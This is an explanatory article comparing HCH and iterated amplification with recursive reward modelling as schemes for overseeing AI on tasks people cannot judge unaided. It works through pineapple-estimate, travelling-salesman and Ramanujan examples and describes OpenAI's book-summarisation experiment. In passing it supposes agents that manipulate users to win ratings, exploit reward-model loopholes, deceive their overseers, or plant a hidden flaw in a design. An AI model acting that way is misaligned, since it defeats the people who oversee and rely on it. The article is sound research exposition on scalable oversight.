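# Decomposing generation versus decomposing evaluation in recursive oversight of AI

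## What are HCH and recursive reward modelling?

HCH and recursive reward modelling are two designs for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge unaided. Machine learning needs a training signal, some measure of how good each attempt was. A program can score a game of Go, a person can supply the right labels for photographs, and for many other tasks a person can compare two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the remaining tasks as "beyond human scale". Their examples are setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks, or take in enough of the situation to judge how an agent performed them. Long-run results, such as several years of growth figures, can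 sometimes serve as the signal, but an agent would learn from them very slowly. A short-term proxy such as user satisfaction is faster but riskier, because an agent trained hard on users' ratings may learn to manipulate the users.

HCH and recursive reward modelling both divide hard work into pieces that a person can handle. HCH divides the work of producing an answer. Recursive reward modelling lets an agent produce the answer however training has taught it to, and divides only the work of judging it. Since 2018, researchers have argued over whether this gives recursive reward modelling a wider reach. A scheme's reach is the set of tasks on which it can produce correct answers that its overseers have grounds to trust.

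### HCH

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend), introduced HCH in 2016. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and is recursive, like the process it describes. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, explains HCH using a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. Given a question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would say if he could consult that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

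In symbols, let H(Q, M) be the answer that a person H gives to question Q with access to a machine M. Then HCH is a machine that satisfies

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

for every question Q. Zhu pictures it as an infinite tree of people in boxes. Each can break up a question, hand the parts to people in further boxes, and get the answers back instantly.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the question "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" to illustrate a model that imitates an expert's reasoning. The example has the same structure as HCH. The person at the top doesn't know the answer and asks three subquestions: what the population of Denmark is, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. The paper gives no figures, but suppose the replies are six million people, one pineapple a year, and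 two weeks. Danes eat six million pineapples a year, and the country holds about two weeks' worth at any moment, so the person at the top multiplies six million by 2/52 and reports roughly 230,000.

Nobody in this tree has counted any pineapples. The person at the top chose the subquestions and combined the replies, and someone further down who didn't know the population could have split that question too, perhaps by region. Each step is short, but the quality of the final answer depends on whether people choose sensible subquestions and notice when they have misread a reply. If the storage time came back as "fourteen" with no unit, and the person took it to mean weeks instead of days, the estimate would be seven times too high.

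The tree is useful only if the questions get smaller as they pass down it. If Hugh always forwards his question unaltered, each copy does the same, and nobody ever answers. A workable policy is for Hugh to answer the questions he can and divide the rest into smaller ones. If a chain of questions never ends, the equation above can also have more than one solution. For example, if a reply were so compelling that anyone who read it gave the same reply, a machine that always returned it would satisfy the definition. Christiano accepts this and thinks that ruling out the bad solutions would require separate work.

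Nobody can run HCH. Even a tree limited to ten levels, in which each person asks ten subquestions, would need more than 1.1 billion people. HCH is useful as an ideal, a fairly exact way of describing what a person would conclude about a question after thinking for as long as they liked.

HCH has a weak and a strong form, which differ in what people in the tree can pass to one another. In weak HCH, they can pass only text short enough for the recipient to read, which rules out some tasks that look easy. Ought, an organisation that studied how people break tasks down, gives an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Weak HCH can't sort a list with a million entries, because there is no way even to show the list to the first person.

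Strong HCH avoids this limit with pointers. A pointer is a short label for text stored elsewhere, and the person who receives one can open it or pass it along unopened. The first person receives the long list as something like "the list whose first entry is [1] and whose remaining entries are [2]". She asks one copy of herself to sort [2], gets back a pointer [3] to the sorted result, and asks another copy to insert [1] at the right place in [3]. Each person reads only a line or two. Pointers can also lead to other people in the tree, so a person can ask follow-up questions of someone who has already worked on part of the problem. Zhu describes strong HCH slightly differently, as people who communicate directly and share an external memory. In both versions, the tree can work on material too large to fit in a single message.

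The two forms have caused some confusion. According to Zhu, most people who said "HCH" in 2018 meant the weak form, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

### Iterated amplification

HCH is a definition, and it contains no learning. Iterated amplification is the attempt to approximate it by training a model. Christiano and colleagues start with a person H and a model X that begins by answering at random. They let H answer questions with the help of several copies of X, and they treat the person and the copies together as one composite system, Amplify(X). X then learns from Amplify(X) in the way a model would ordinarily learn from a person alone. In the version they implemented, four processes run side by side:

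1. H receives a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to X one after another, reads X's replies and writes an answer. The system records every decision that H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help, which yields a large stock of questions paired with answers.
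4. X learns to give those answers directly, with no subquestions at all.

The second model is used to save labour. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, so it needs far fewer human examples than X needs training examples.

Early in training X's replies are useless, and X can learn only the answers that H finds without help. Once X has learned these, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. Amplify(X) stays modestly ahead of X throughout, and X keeps learning from it. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), illustrates the splitting with network defence. A person could divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways in which the two might interact. The smallest jobs are ones like deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.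 The method assumes that people can both split up the job and do the smallest pieces.

It is easy to see how this leads towards HCH if one pretends that X copies its target perfectly. Let X₀ be the unaided person, and let each new model match the person helped by the last one:

Xₙ₊₁ = Amplify(Xₙ)

X₁ then answers like a person with one layer of helpers, X₂ like a person whose helpers have helpers, and Xₙ like a tree of people with n layers below the top. If everybody asks k subquestions, Xₙ is a single model that does the work of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ people. HCH is the limit as n grows without bound. Real training copies imperfectly, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that, if all goes well, the final agent "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of H.

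The finished model does not contain the tree. Each round of training uses one step of splitting to generate data and then discards it, so X may reach its answers in a completely different way from H. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it whole. According to Zhu, readers very often miss that no trained agent in the process thinks like HCH. The closest resemblance comes during amplification, when copies of an agent divide up a task.

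*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* reports experiments on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. For supervision, it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas the ordinary method needed tens of millions of labelled answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the decomposing instead of a human, and the paper says the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that training against a moving target can be stable, but they don't test the part of the scheme that depends on people.

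*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which the model learns to imitate the amplified person. This is the version that aims at HCH.

### Reward modelling and its recursive form

Recursive reward modelling starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Ordinarily a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that scores what the agent does, but for most real tasks nobody knows how to write that rule.

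In reward modelling the system learns the rule from people. A user gives feedback on what the agent has done, for instance by saying which of two attempts is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the agent learns to score well according to the reward model. Both learn at the same time, so the user can see and correct any loopholes the agent finds in the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". The user conveys what counts as a good outcome, and the agent works out how to get there. The user doesn't need to know which of the agent's actions deserve credit for a good result, which is often the hardest thing to know.

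This helps only if judging is easier than doing, which the paper states as Assumption 2: for many tasks that people want to solve, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" can mean that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or it can be understood by analogy with the formal notions of difficulty in computer science. The paper concedes exceptions, such as questions with a yes or no answer. Where the assumption holds, a user can train an agent to do tasks that the user could not do.

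Reward modelling still leaves out tasks whose outcomes the user can't judge. Leike and colleagues list several kinds: machine code is too technical, a corporate network is too complex, and the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem appear too late. They propose applying reward modelling recursively to such tasks.

1. Train a first agent, A₁, by reward modelling on a task simple enough for the user to judge alone.
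2. Train a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. The user judges A₂'s outcomes with A₁'s help, and the reward model for A₂ learns from these assisted judgements.
3. Continue in the same way, with agent Aₖ₋₁ helping the user to judge the outcomes of agent Aₖ.

Aₖ₋₁ can help by supplying background information, summarising data, solving a subproblem that the user has separated out, or interpreting Aₖ's internal workings. The two agents therefore have different jobs. If Aₖ's job is to draw up a plan, Aₖ₋₁'s job might be to point out the plan's largest weakness. The user then makes two fairly small decisions, whether the weakness is real and how much it matters, and scores the plan accordingly. The same judgement can train both agents, rewarding Aₖ for a sound plan and Aₖ₋₁ for a valid objection. A critique is a statement of a specific flaw, offered to help someone judge an answer, and an assisted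 human is a person who judges with this kind of help.

The agents need not be trained one after another. Leike and colleagues think that training them jointly may make more sense in practice, and several of them could be copies of one model in different roles. But each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, or the chain never reaches a task that an unaided person can check. The user's breakdown of the evaluation must also be complete, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.

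The argument for trusting the last agent resembles a proof by induction. The user can confirm without help that A₁ is trustworthy, and if a trustworthy Aₖ₋₁ is enough to make Aₖ trustworthy, then every agent in the chain is. The second step is doubtful because small mistakes by one agent might lead to larger mistakes in the training of the next, and the paper leaves open whether training can keep them from growing.

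Recursive reward modelling decomposes only the evaluation of the agent's task, as Jan Leike, the paper's first author, explained to a reader who thought that the agents divide the task among themselves like the people in HCH. People new to the scheme tend to make this assumption, but Leike said that the reader was describing imitation of expert reasoning. In the pineapple example, the agent might multiply three numbers, work from shipping records, or rely on a statistical regularity that nobody has put into words. The user receives an estimate, preferably with an explanation, and has assistants to check the population figure or look for something the explanation leaves out. The user may also comment on how the agent reached the estimate but doesn't have to, and this may be impractical if the model's workings are hard to interpret.

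### Two designs within one family

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling where Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning. Christiano agrees, although he believes the DeepMind group arrived at the idea mostly independently. He uses "iterated amplification" for any procedure that alternates between making an agent more capable, usually by letting several copies work on the parts of a problem, and training a new, efficient agent from the stronger system that results. In their 2018 amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for a variant in which Amplify(X) defines a reward for X to maximise, and they suspected that many important applications would need something similar.

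The disagreement is between two designs in the same family, which differ in what the new agent learns from the assisted human. In the design that approximates HCH, the agent learns to reproduce the human's answers, while in recursive reward modelling the human gives scores and the agent learns to earn high ones, using any method that emerges in training. Leike and colleagues expected that imitating an expert's reasoning would produce agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but that this approach might not be economically competitive with recursive reward modelling. In their view, that depends on the quality of the reasoning being imitated and on whether the task really is easier to evaluate than to perform.

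## What does each scheme break into human-sized steps?

Suppose a driver has to visit 20 towns and return home, and wants a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres. A table gives the distance between each pair of towns. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem. Both schemes can handle it, but people do very different work in each.

### Twenty towns

Under HCH, people have to produce the trip together, so somebody has to know a method that can be done in small pieces. Trying every order is one such method, but 20 towns allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. The Held-Karp method, published in 1962 by Richard Bellman and independently by Michael Held and Richard Karp, is far quicker. It relies on a simple observation. Say the shortest route from home through some set of towns finishes with the leg from Leeds to York. Then the part that ends at Leeds must be the shortest way from home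 to Leeds through the same towns without York. If a shorter way existed, the driver could swap it in and shorten the whole route.

In symbols, let g(S, e) be the length of the shortest route that starts at home, passes once through every town in the set S and ends at e, one of the towns in S. Then

g(S, e) = the smallest value of g(S without e, m) + d(m, e),

where m runs over the other towns in S and d(m, e) is the distance from m to e.

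A tree of people can carry this out. For each of the 19 towns that might come last before home, the person at the top asks someone for the length of the shortest route that starts at home, passes through all the other towns and ends at that town. She adds the distance from that town back to home to each answer and keeps the smallest total. Each person she asked has the same job with one town fewer, and so asks 18 questions. This continues down to people with only one town, who read its distance from home off the table. Nobody does more than 19 additions and 18 comparisons.

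Each person does little work, but the tree is enormous. If everybody started from scratch, the bottom row alone would hold about 10¹⁷ people, nearly all of them repeating somebody else's work, because only about five million different questions can come up. Ought describes a remedy called caching, which stores each reply and reuses it whenever the same question returns. With caching, n towns take at most about n²·2ⁿ small steps, or 4 × 10⁸ for 20 towns. At ten seconds a step, one person working day and night would need about 130 years. Iterated amplification would spare people most of this labour, since a trained model gives the replies, but it would still need a person who knows that the question can be split up this way.

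Under recursive reward modelling, the agent gives an ordered list of towns. The person judging it looks up the 20 legs, adds them, compares the total with 1,000 kilometres and checks that each town appears exactly once. That comes to about 60 small steps, or ten minutes' work at the same pace. Five people could split the work by taking four legs each. None of them needs to know how the agent found the route, which might have come from the Held-Karp method, a guess or patterns learned from millions of earlier maps. With 40 towns, the check takes twice as long, while the Held-Karp estimate grows about four-million-fold.

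Leike and colleagues use a closely related puzzle to argue that evaluation is often easier than production. The task is to find a round trip through a network that visits every point once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a trip in the worst case, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly.

The example favours evaluation in some respects. The agent still has to find the route, and a quick check doesn't make the search easier. If the agent fails, the check shows only that its route is too long, not whether a shorter one exists. The people in HCH also wouldn't always need a method as thorough as Held-Karp. They could build a route by always going to the nearest unvisited town, then remove the crossings, and the result would often be good enough. They would need the full method only when 1,000 kilometres is close to the shortest possible length.

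Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls the two ways of splitting work "factored generation" and "factored evaluation". In a generation experiment, a participant might list all the nouns in a sentence. In the evaluation version, the participant says whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer to the same question. Ought moved from generation to evaluation in March 2019, partly because checking is often easier than doing, as with a Sudoku, and because generating anything interesting took extremely large trees of work. Ought also saw no point in using decomposition to reproduce the skills of experts, human or machine, who could already give good answers, when it would be enough to judge those answers.

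However, Ought's trees stayed large after the switch. In its new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters of a text had to choose between answers from two experts who had read all of it, one of whom was trying to mislead the judge. Any follow-up question went to another judge, who faced the same kind of choice. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. A typical question was what a music reviewer thought of an album, which a judge can't answer by adding up parts of the review.

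### Judging a novel and a research paper

Leike and colleagues apply recursive reward modelling to two tasks that are closer to a review than to a road map. The first is writing a fantasy novel. To give the agent a single score, an unaided user would have to read the whole book and assess its quality. They propose giving the user an assistant that

- summarises the plot,
- checks the spelling and grammar,
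- summarises how the characters develop, and
- assesses the flow of the prose.

The other task is to run a series of experiments and write a research paper about them. The assistant checks whether the agent performed the experiments correctly, whether the paper reports the results accurately, and whether it is clear, interesting and novel. Leike and colleagues point out that assessing a research result is often much easier than writing an excellent paper, and that large networks of peer reviewers routinely make such assessments.

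They consider each of the assistant's jobs on the novel strictly simpler than writing a novel, because each job concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text. Most educated people could do these jobs, given the time. The scheme also needs the jobs, taken together, to cover everything that matters.

The assistant learns by reward modelling too, so nobody has to specify how to summarise a plot. It writes summaries, and the user scores them. If the user can't score a summary without reading the novel, another agent can help, perhaps by finding the passage each sentence is based on. The user then compares one sentence with one passage at a time and decides whether they match. The user can do this without help, so the recursion can stop there.

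At every level of this example, an agent produces the work by whatever method it chooses. The human-sized steps are the user's judgements of whether a passage supports a sentence, then whether the summary is sound, and then, with the other kinds of help, whether the novel is good.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* also breaks a question into smaller and smaller ones. A person who wears glasses wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the surgery will save more money and time than it takes. The person can't tell who is right, so they ask what factors to consider, how surgery and glasses compare on each, and what decision follows from the comparison. Experts may disagree about the factors too, so the person asks what factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts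 discuss and what factors the latest clinical trial mentions. Anyone can judge the answers by reading the posts and the trial.

Reading ten posts shows what they contain, though, and somebody still has to judge whether they are a good guide to eye surgery. The quality of the final verdict therefore depends on how well the small questions represent the large one. The helper tasks for the research paper vary in the same way. To judge whether the paper is clear, a user can read a page and check whether it makes sense. Judging novelty takes more work. An agent could look for the most similar earlier papers and the user could compare them one at a time, but neither would notice a paper that the search had missed. It is harder still to say which small judgements would add up to the verdict that a paper is interesting.

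### The two trees

Evan Hubinger draws both schemes as trees in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In the tree for HCH, every node is a person, and the arrows represent questions and answers passed between them. Training also involves models, but a model that perfectly imitates an assisted person gives the same answers as that person, so the tree can show that person in place of the model at every level.

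The same trick fails for recursive reward modelling. Write Amplify(M) for a person with help from a model M, as before, and RM for a complete round of reward modelling. The two schemes then look like this:

Imitation: Xₖ = Amplify(Xₖ₋₁)

Recursive reward modelling: Mₖ = RM(Amplify(Mₖ₋₁))

With imitation, both sides of the equation produce the same kind of output. If Xₖ produces a route through 20 towns, so does the assisted person it learned from. In recursive reward modelling, Mₖ produces a route while the assisted person produces a score, so neither can replace the other. Hubinger's tree therefore keeps the agents. It has an agent at the top, then the person who judged it, then the agents who helped that person, then the people who judged those agents, and so on. It needs two kinds of arrow, one for passing on information and one for a complete round of reward modelling.

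The lower levels also contribute something different in each tree. In HCH, people further down work out the pieces of the final route, so if one of them misreads the distance from Leeds to York, the mistake can go straight into the answer. In recursive reward modelling, the lower levels affect only the route's score, which is one of many examples that shape the agent. An occasional mistake should therefore do less damage, but the agent can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make every time.

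Hubinger finds HCH easier to reason about because it consists entirely of people, and its designers can choose those people and control what they do. The other tree has agents at every second level, each produced by its own training process. He finds it hard to form a clear model of what the whole tree would do, and some of the agents might be deceptive. But people in that tree only have to give feedback, not demonstrate how to do anything, so in the example of the 20 towns they don't need the Held-Karp method.

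### What people split up and how the model learns

Designing a scheme involves two separate choices. One is whether people break down the production of an answer or the judgement of it, and the other is how the agent learns from the result. Saying only that HCH uses imitation and recursive reward modelling uses reinforcement learning conflates these choices.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, classifies schemes by what their agents learn to do. Agents in what he calls task-based schemes, such as HCH and iterated amplification, learn to perform the task or reason in a particular way. Agents in reward-based schemes, such as recursive reward modelling, learn to provide a reward signal that gives another system good incentives. This matches the distinction between decomposing generation and decomposing evaluation, and it doesn't specify how the final model learns. Christiano has said that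 distillation, the step in which a new model learns from the amplified one, can use reinforcement learning, and he usually has this in mind when he describes iterated amplification. The use of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't distinguish recursive reward modelling from iterated amplification.

The 20 towns show what each combination would involve.

| | The agent learns by imitation | The agent learns from reward |
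|---|---|---|
| People decompose generation | People work out a route by the Held-Karp method, and the agent learns to copy it. | People work out a route by the Held-Karp method, and the agent earns more reward the closer its own route comes to theirs. |
| People decompose evaluation | The agent tries many routes, people pick out those that pass the check, and the agent learns to copy these. | The agent earns reward for every route that passes the check. |

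The top left cell is the design that approximates HCH, and the bottom right is recursive reward modelling. In the top right cell, a worked answer shows the agent what people want, but an agent that can't copy it exactly also needs some measure of how far off it is. This problem was another of Ought's reasons for changing direction. Similarity to the worked answer can be a poor measure. If the task is to find the shortest route through several towns, a route that leaves out one town looks almost identical to the right one but is useless, while a completely different route might be just as short. Decomposed evaluation provides the measure the agent needs because it directly rates whatever the agent produces.

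The names of the schemes overlap for the same reason. If iterated amplification uses reinforcement learning, and the reward comes from a person who uses assistants to judge how good a given answer is, the scheme belongs in the bottom row. Ought describes factored evaluation as effectively the same as amplification that uses reinforcement learning as the distillation step.

Whether recursive reward modelling can reach further than HCH depends more on the rows of the table than on the columns. In the top row, somebody has to know how to find a short route, whereas nobody has to in the bottom row, even if the agent there learns only by copying its own successes. The column affects how well the training works. Shah expects task-based schemes to be cleaner when everything goes right, and reward-based schemes to be more robust when optimisation is difficult, as it usually is in practice.

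### Summarising whole books

OpenAI combined the two approaches in an experiment on summarising entire novels. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents it as the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. People took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary, so collecting human judgements of whole-book summaries in the ordinary way would have been very expensive.

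Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe how the system worked:

1. A program cut the book into passages of around 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which gave about 200 passages for an average book.
2. A model summarised each passage. It could also see summaries of earlier passages, so that it had some idea of the story so far.
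3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the same model summarised the result. This continued, usually for three rounds, until a single summary covered the whole book.

The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It first learned to imitate human-written summaries, and was then trained with reward modelling, in which people compared pairs of its summaries. Each summary at each level was a separate task with its own reward.

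Wu and colleagues' summarisation method belongs mostly in the top right of the table. The program split the production of the summary into parts and built the final version from them. Within each part, the model learned from reward based on people's comparisons, so it could summarise in any way and didn't have to match a worked answer. Wu and colleagues call the method a specific instance of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They add that it is also a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are seen as a way to help people judge the higher ones.

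The second description fits less well because, above the lowest level, people compared each summary only with the shorter summaries that had gone into it, not with the book. If a lower summary contained a mistake, the model could repeat it without being marked down for it. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book, with the lower summaries as an aid. They chose the simpler version partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

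OpenAI tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, about the average for human summaries according to OpenAI, and over 15% scored a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than those written by people. At the larger of the two model sizes, models trained with reinforcement learning did significantly better than those trained by imitation alone.

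Splitting the book up caused many of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mysteries, where a detail becomes important only much later, and with love or resentment that builds through hints too small to include in any chapter summary. Errors also accumulated as summaries were combined into higher-level ones, and the whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. More training at the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the opening passages and the summary that joined them did about as well as one trained on every part of the tree.

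An agent that read the whole chapter would probably have recognised the invitation to dance, which is a reason not to decompose generation. But a judge who sees only that passage would also mistake the invitation for a proposal and mark down the agent that got it right. Missing context is therefore a problem for decomposed evaluation too, unless the judge's assistants can find it.

Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarize a whole book directly, because it would have needed to process far more text at once than GPT-3 could. Later language models can process a whole novel, so we can infer little from the 2021 ratings about how well a current model would do. In 2021, OpenAI said it would look for better ways to help people evaluate what models do. In 2022, several of the same researchers trained models to write critiques of whole summaries, solely to help the people judging them.

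## Can human-sized steps produce an idea no single person would have had?

In the 20-town example, the people in HCH needed the Held-Karp method, which somebody had to know beforehand. For many problems nobody knows a method, and the answer comes to someone as a hunch they can't explain. If a tree of people can do only what its members can put into explicit steps, it may never reach such answers.

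### Ramanujan's house numbers

Alex Zhu raised this worry in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations. He credited his family goddess with his ability and described visions of scrolls of mathematics unfolding. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all his claims. Zhu thinks explicit verbal reasoning is adequate to verify these results but sees no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as he knows, no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

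One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find n and a house x such that the house numbers to the left of x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and then asked himself which one.

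A commenter replied that this is less mysterious than it sounds. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. If the two are equal, then

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying by 8 and writing a for 2n + 1 and b for 2x turns this into

a² − 2b² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have solved with continued fractions for centuries. The one needed here is the continued fraction for √2:

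1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting it off after more and more terms gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, is a solution a/b. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is just too short, and 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204.

The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions at once, especially someone who had worked with them as much as Ramanujan had. Another famous story has a similar explanation. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy mentioned that his taxi had a dull number, 1729, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). According to Bruce Berndt, who proved the thousands of theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, Ramanujan had written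 down this fact before he came to Cambridge. Berndt believes Ramanujan worked out every step of his results.

This makes Ramanujan seem more like other mathematicians, but it doesn't settle whether HCH could match him. His speed came from many hours of practice, whereas Ought gives each person in the tree 15 minutes. If that person is a number theorist, every copy of her starts with her training, and one of them may well recognise Pell's equation. If she isn't, the people in the tree have to build up equivalent knowledge in writing and pass it on. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes this as difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, in which people add to a shared memory and each contributes about as much as an ant does to its colony.

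### Long chains of small insights

The FAQ makes the bold claim that all difficult and creative insights are chains of smaller and easier ones. To make progress on a mathematical problem, someone can list possible approaches, then try each one and treat whatever remains as a new problem. To find those approaches, they can look at individual features of the problem and ask whether they have solved anything similar. In the house puzzle, one person could add the numbers on the left, another could add those on the right, a third could simplify the equation, and a fourth could look for known equations of the same form.

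The FAQ supports the claim with a thought experiment. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion years.

Nobody has measured these ratios, and the calculation fails if a given person could never reach some ideas, however long they thought. Christiano believes that chimpanzees have such a limit but that most people above some threshold of intelligence do not. Dividing the work into short shifts also matters, because two billion years is about 70 trillion shifts of 15 minutes, and the person working each shift can pass on what they learned only in writing.

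Dividing work into short shifts doesn't, in principle, limit what people can compute together. Ought points out that a tree with pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. For example, the people could simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with each person performing one step. So if any program could do what Ramanujan did, the tree could run it. But somebody would have to supply the program, and the people running it might not know how it worked or whether to trust it.

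### Knowing what a program knows

Christiano uses "universality" for a more demanding property, the one Zhu's title refers to. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he asks whether a system such as HCH can be at least as well informed as any computation of comparable size. He cares about this because the tree is meant to oversee AI systems, and an AI could use information its overseer lacks against the overseer. For example, if an AI designs a computer with a hidden flaw that would actually let an attacker take control, a universal overseer would know about the flaw.

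We can find out what HCH believes by asking it. Most programs can't answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring their beliefs from their behaviour. For instance, if a chess program is trying to win, its moves indicate which positions it considers good. HCH has to compete with the beliefs inferred by every such method. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the vaguest part of the definition.

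He then defines what it means for one set of beliefs to dominate another. Let E₁[X] be HCH's estimate of some quantity X, let E₂[X] be the program's, and let E stand for the expectations of an outside observer. From the observer's point of view, HCH dominates the program if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what the observer then expects HCH to estimate. Suppose HCH gives a conjecture a 70% chance of being true and the program gives it 20%. An observer who hears both figures settles on 70%, because HCH has already taken account of everything useful that the program knows.

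No fixed system can dominate every program, since programs can be arbitrarily large. Christiano therefore lets the budget of HCH grow with the program. If HCH could simulate a program with a budget of N, a budget of kN should be enough to dominate it, where k is a constant. He wants k to be small, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine with only a modest slowdown.

A commenter on Zhu's post doubted that the overhead would be small. To dominate a theorem-proving program that reasons like Ramanujan, HCH might have to reverse-engineer it. That could mean working out how an opaque algorithm works, and perhaps first developing a good theory of logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved). The commenter thought the number of steps HCH needs could easily grow faster than N, the number the program takes, or even faster than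 any polynomial in N. If N is a million and k is 10, HCH has ten million steps, but it needs a trillion if understanding the program takes N² steps.

Christiano had already granted part of this. He describes a program that predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to certain rules and reading off one entry. There may be an argument for why this works, but finding it could be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people can follow could be much longer than the program. He therefore doesn't expect HCH to find the argument. HCH could instead start from the fact that the predictions are good and search for an interpretation of the other entries that explains both the rules and the program's success. He hopes this search is not much harder than the search that produced the program.

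The budget depends on what counts as the program. In Christiano's main examples, the program includes the search that found the successful method as well as the method itself. If training tried a billion candidates, HCH can use k times the compute needed to try them all, which gives it far more for reverse-engineering than k times the compute needed to run the successful method once.

HCH may not need to reproduce Ramanujan's intuitions either, although Zhu assumed, "perhaps erroneously", that it would. If nearly all of a theorem-prover's past claims have turned out to be true, HCH has good reason to believe the next one. That record is weaker evidence about kinds of claims nobody has been able to check, and it doesn't reveal what other information the program has. Christiano calls his own discussion speculative, and opaque computations that "just work" remain one of his main worries. Another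 commenter, replying to the doubts about overhead, suggested that some uses of HCH should treat any computation HCH can't understand within its budget as a problem. This would be safer, but it would rule out methods that work well and take a lot of computation to understand.

### Trying every possible answer

A track record helps only if a Ramanujan, or a program like him, already exists to make the claims. Without one, HCH can still find his results by brute force.

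People who have never heard of Pell's equation can solve the house puzzle together by dividing up the search, because n has only 451 possible values. The person at the top splits the range in half and gives the halves to two other people, who do the same. After nine rounds, each person at the bottom has at most one value to check, by testing whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square number. The person with 288 gets 41,616, which is 204², and reports the answer.

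This finds one street, while Ramanujan's continued fraction covers all of them. But a continued fraction can be written down too, along with a proof that it works, and a computer can store any text as a string of bits (zeros and ones). The tree can therefore search through every text of a given length:

1. The person at the top asks one person for the best answer that starts with 0, and another for the best answer that starts with 1.
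2. Each of them asks two more people, adding a 0 for one and a 1 for the other, and so on down the tree.
3. After n levels, everyone at the bottom has a complete string of n bits and asks whether it correctly answers the original question. Other people can split up this check if it is too much for one person.
4. Strings that pass the check go back up the tree. Anyone who receives two keeps the better one, and anyone who receives none says so.

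In symbols, let B(p) be the best answer that starts with the bits p. Then

B(p) = the better of B(p0) and B(p1)

as long as p has fewer than n bits. Once it has n bits, B(p) is p itself if p passes the check, and "none" if it doesn't.

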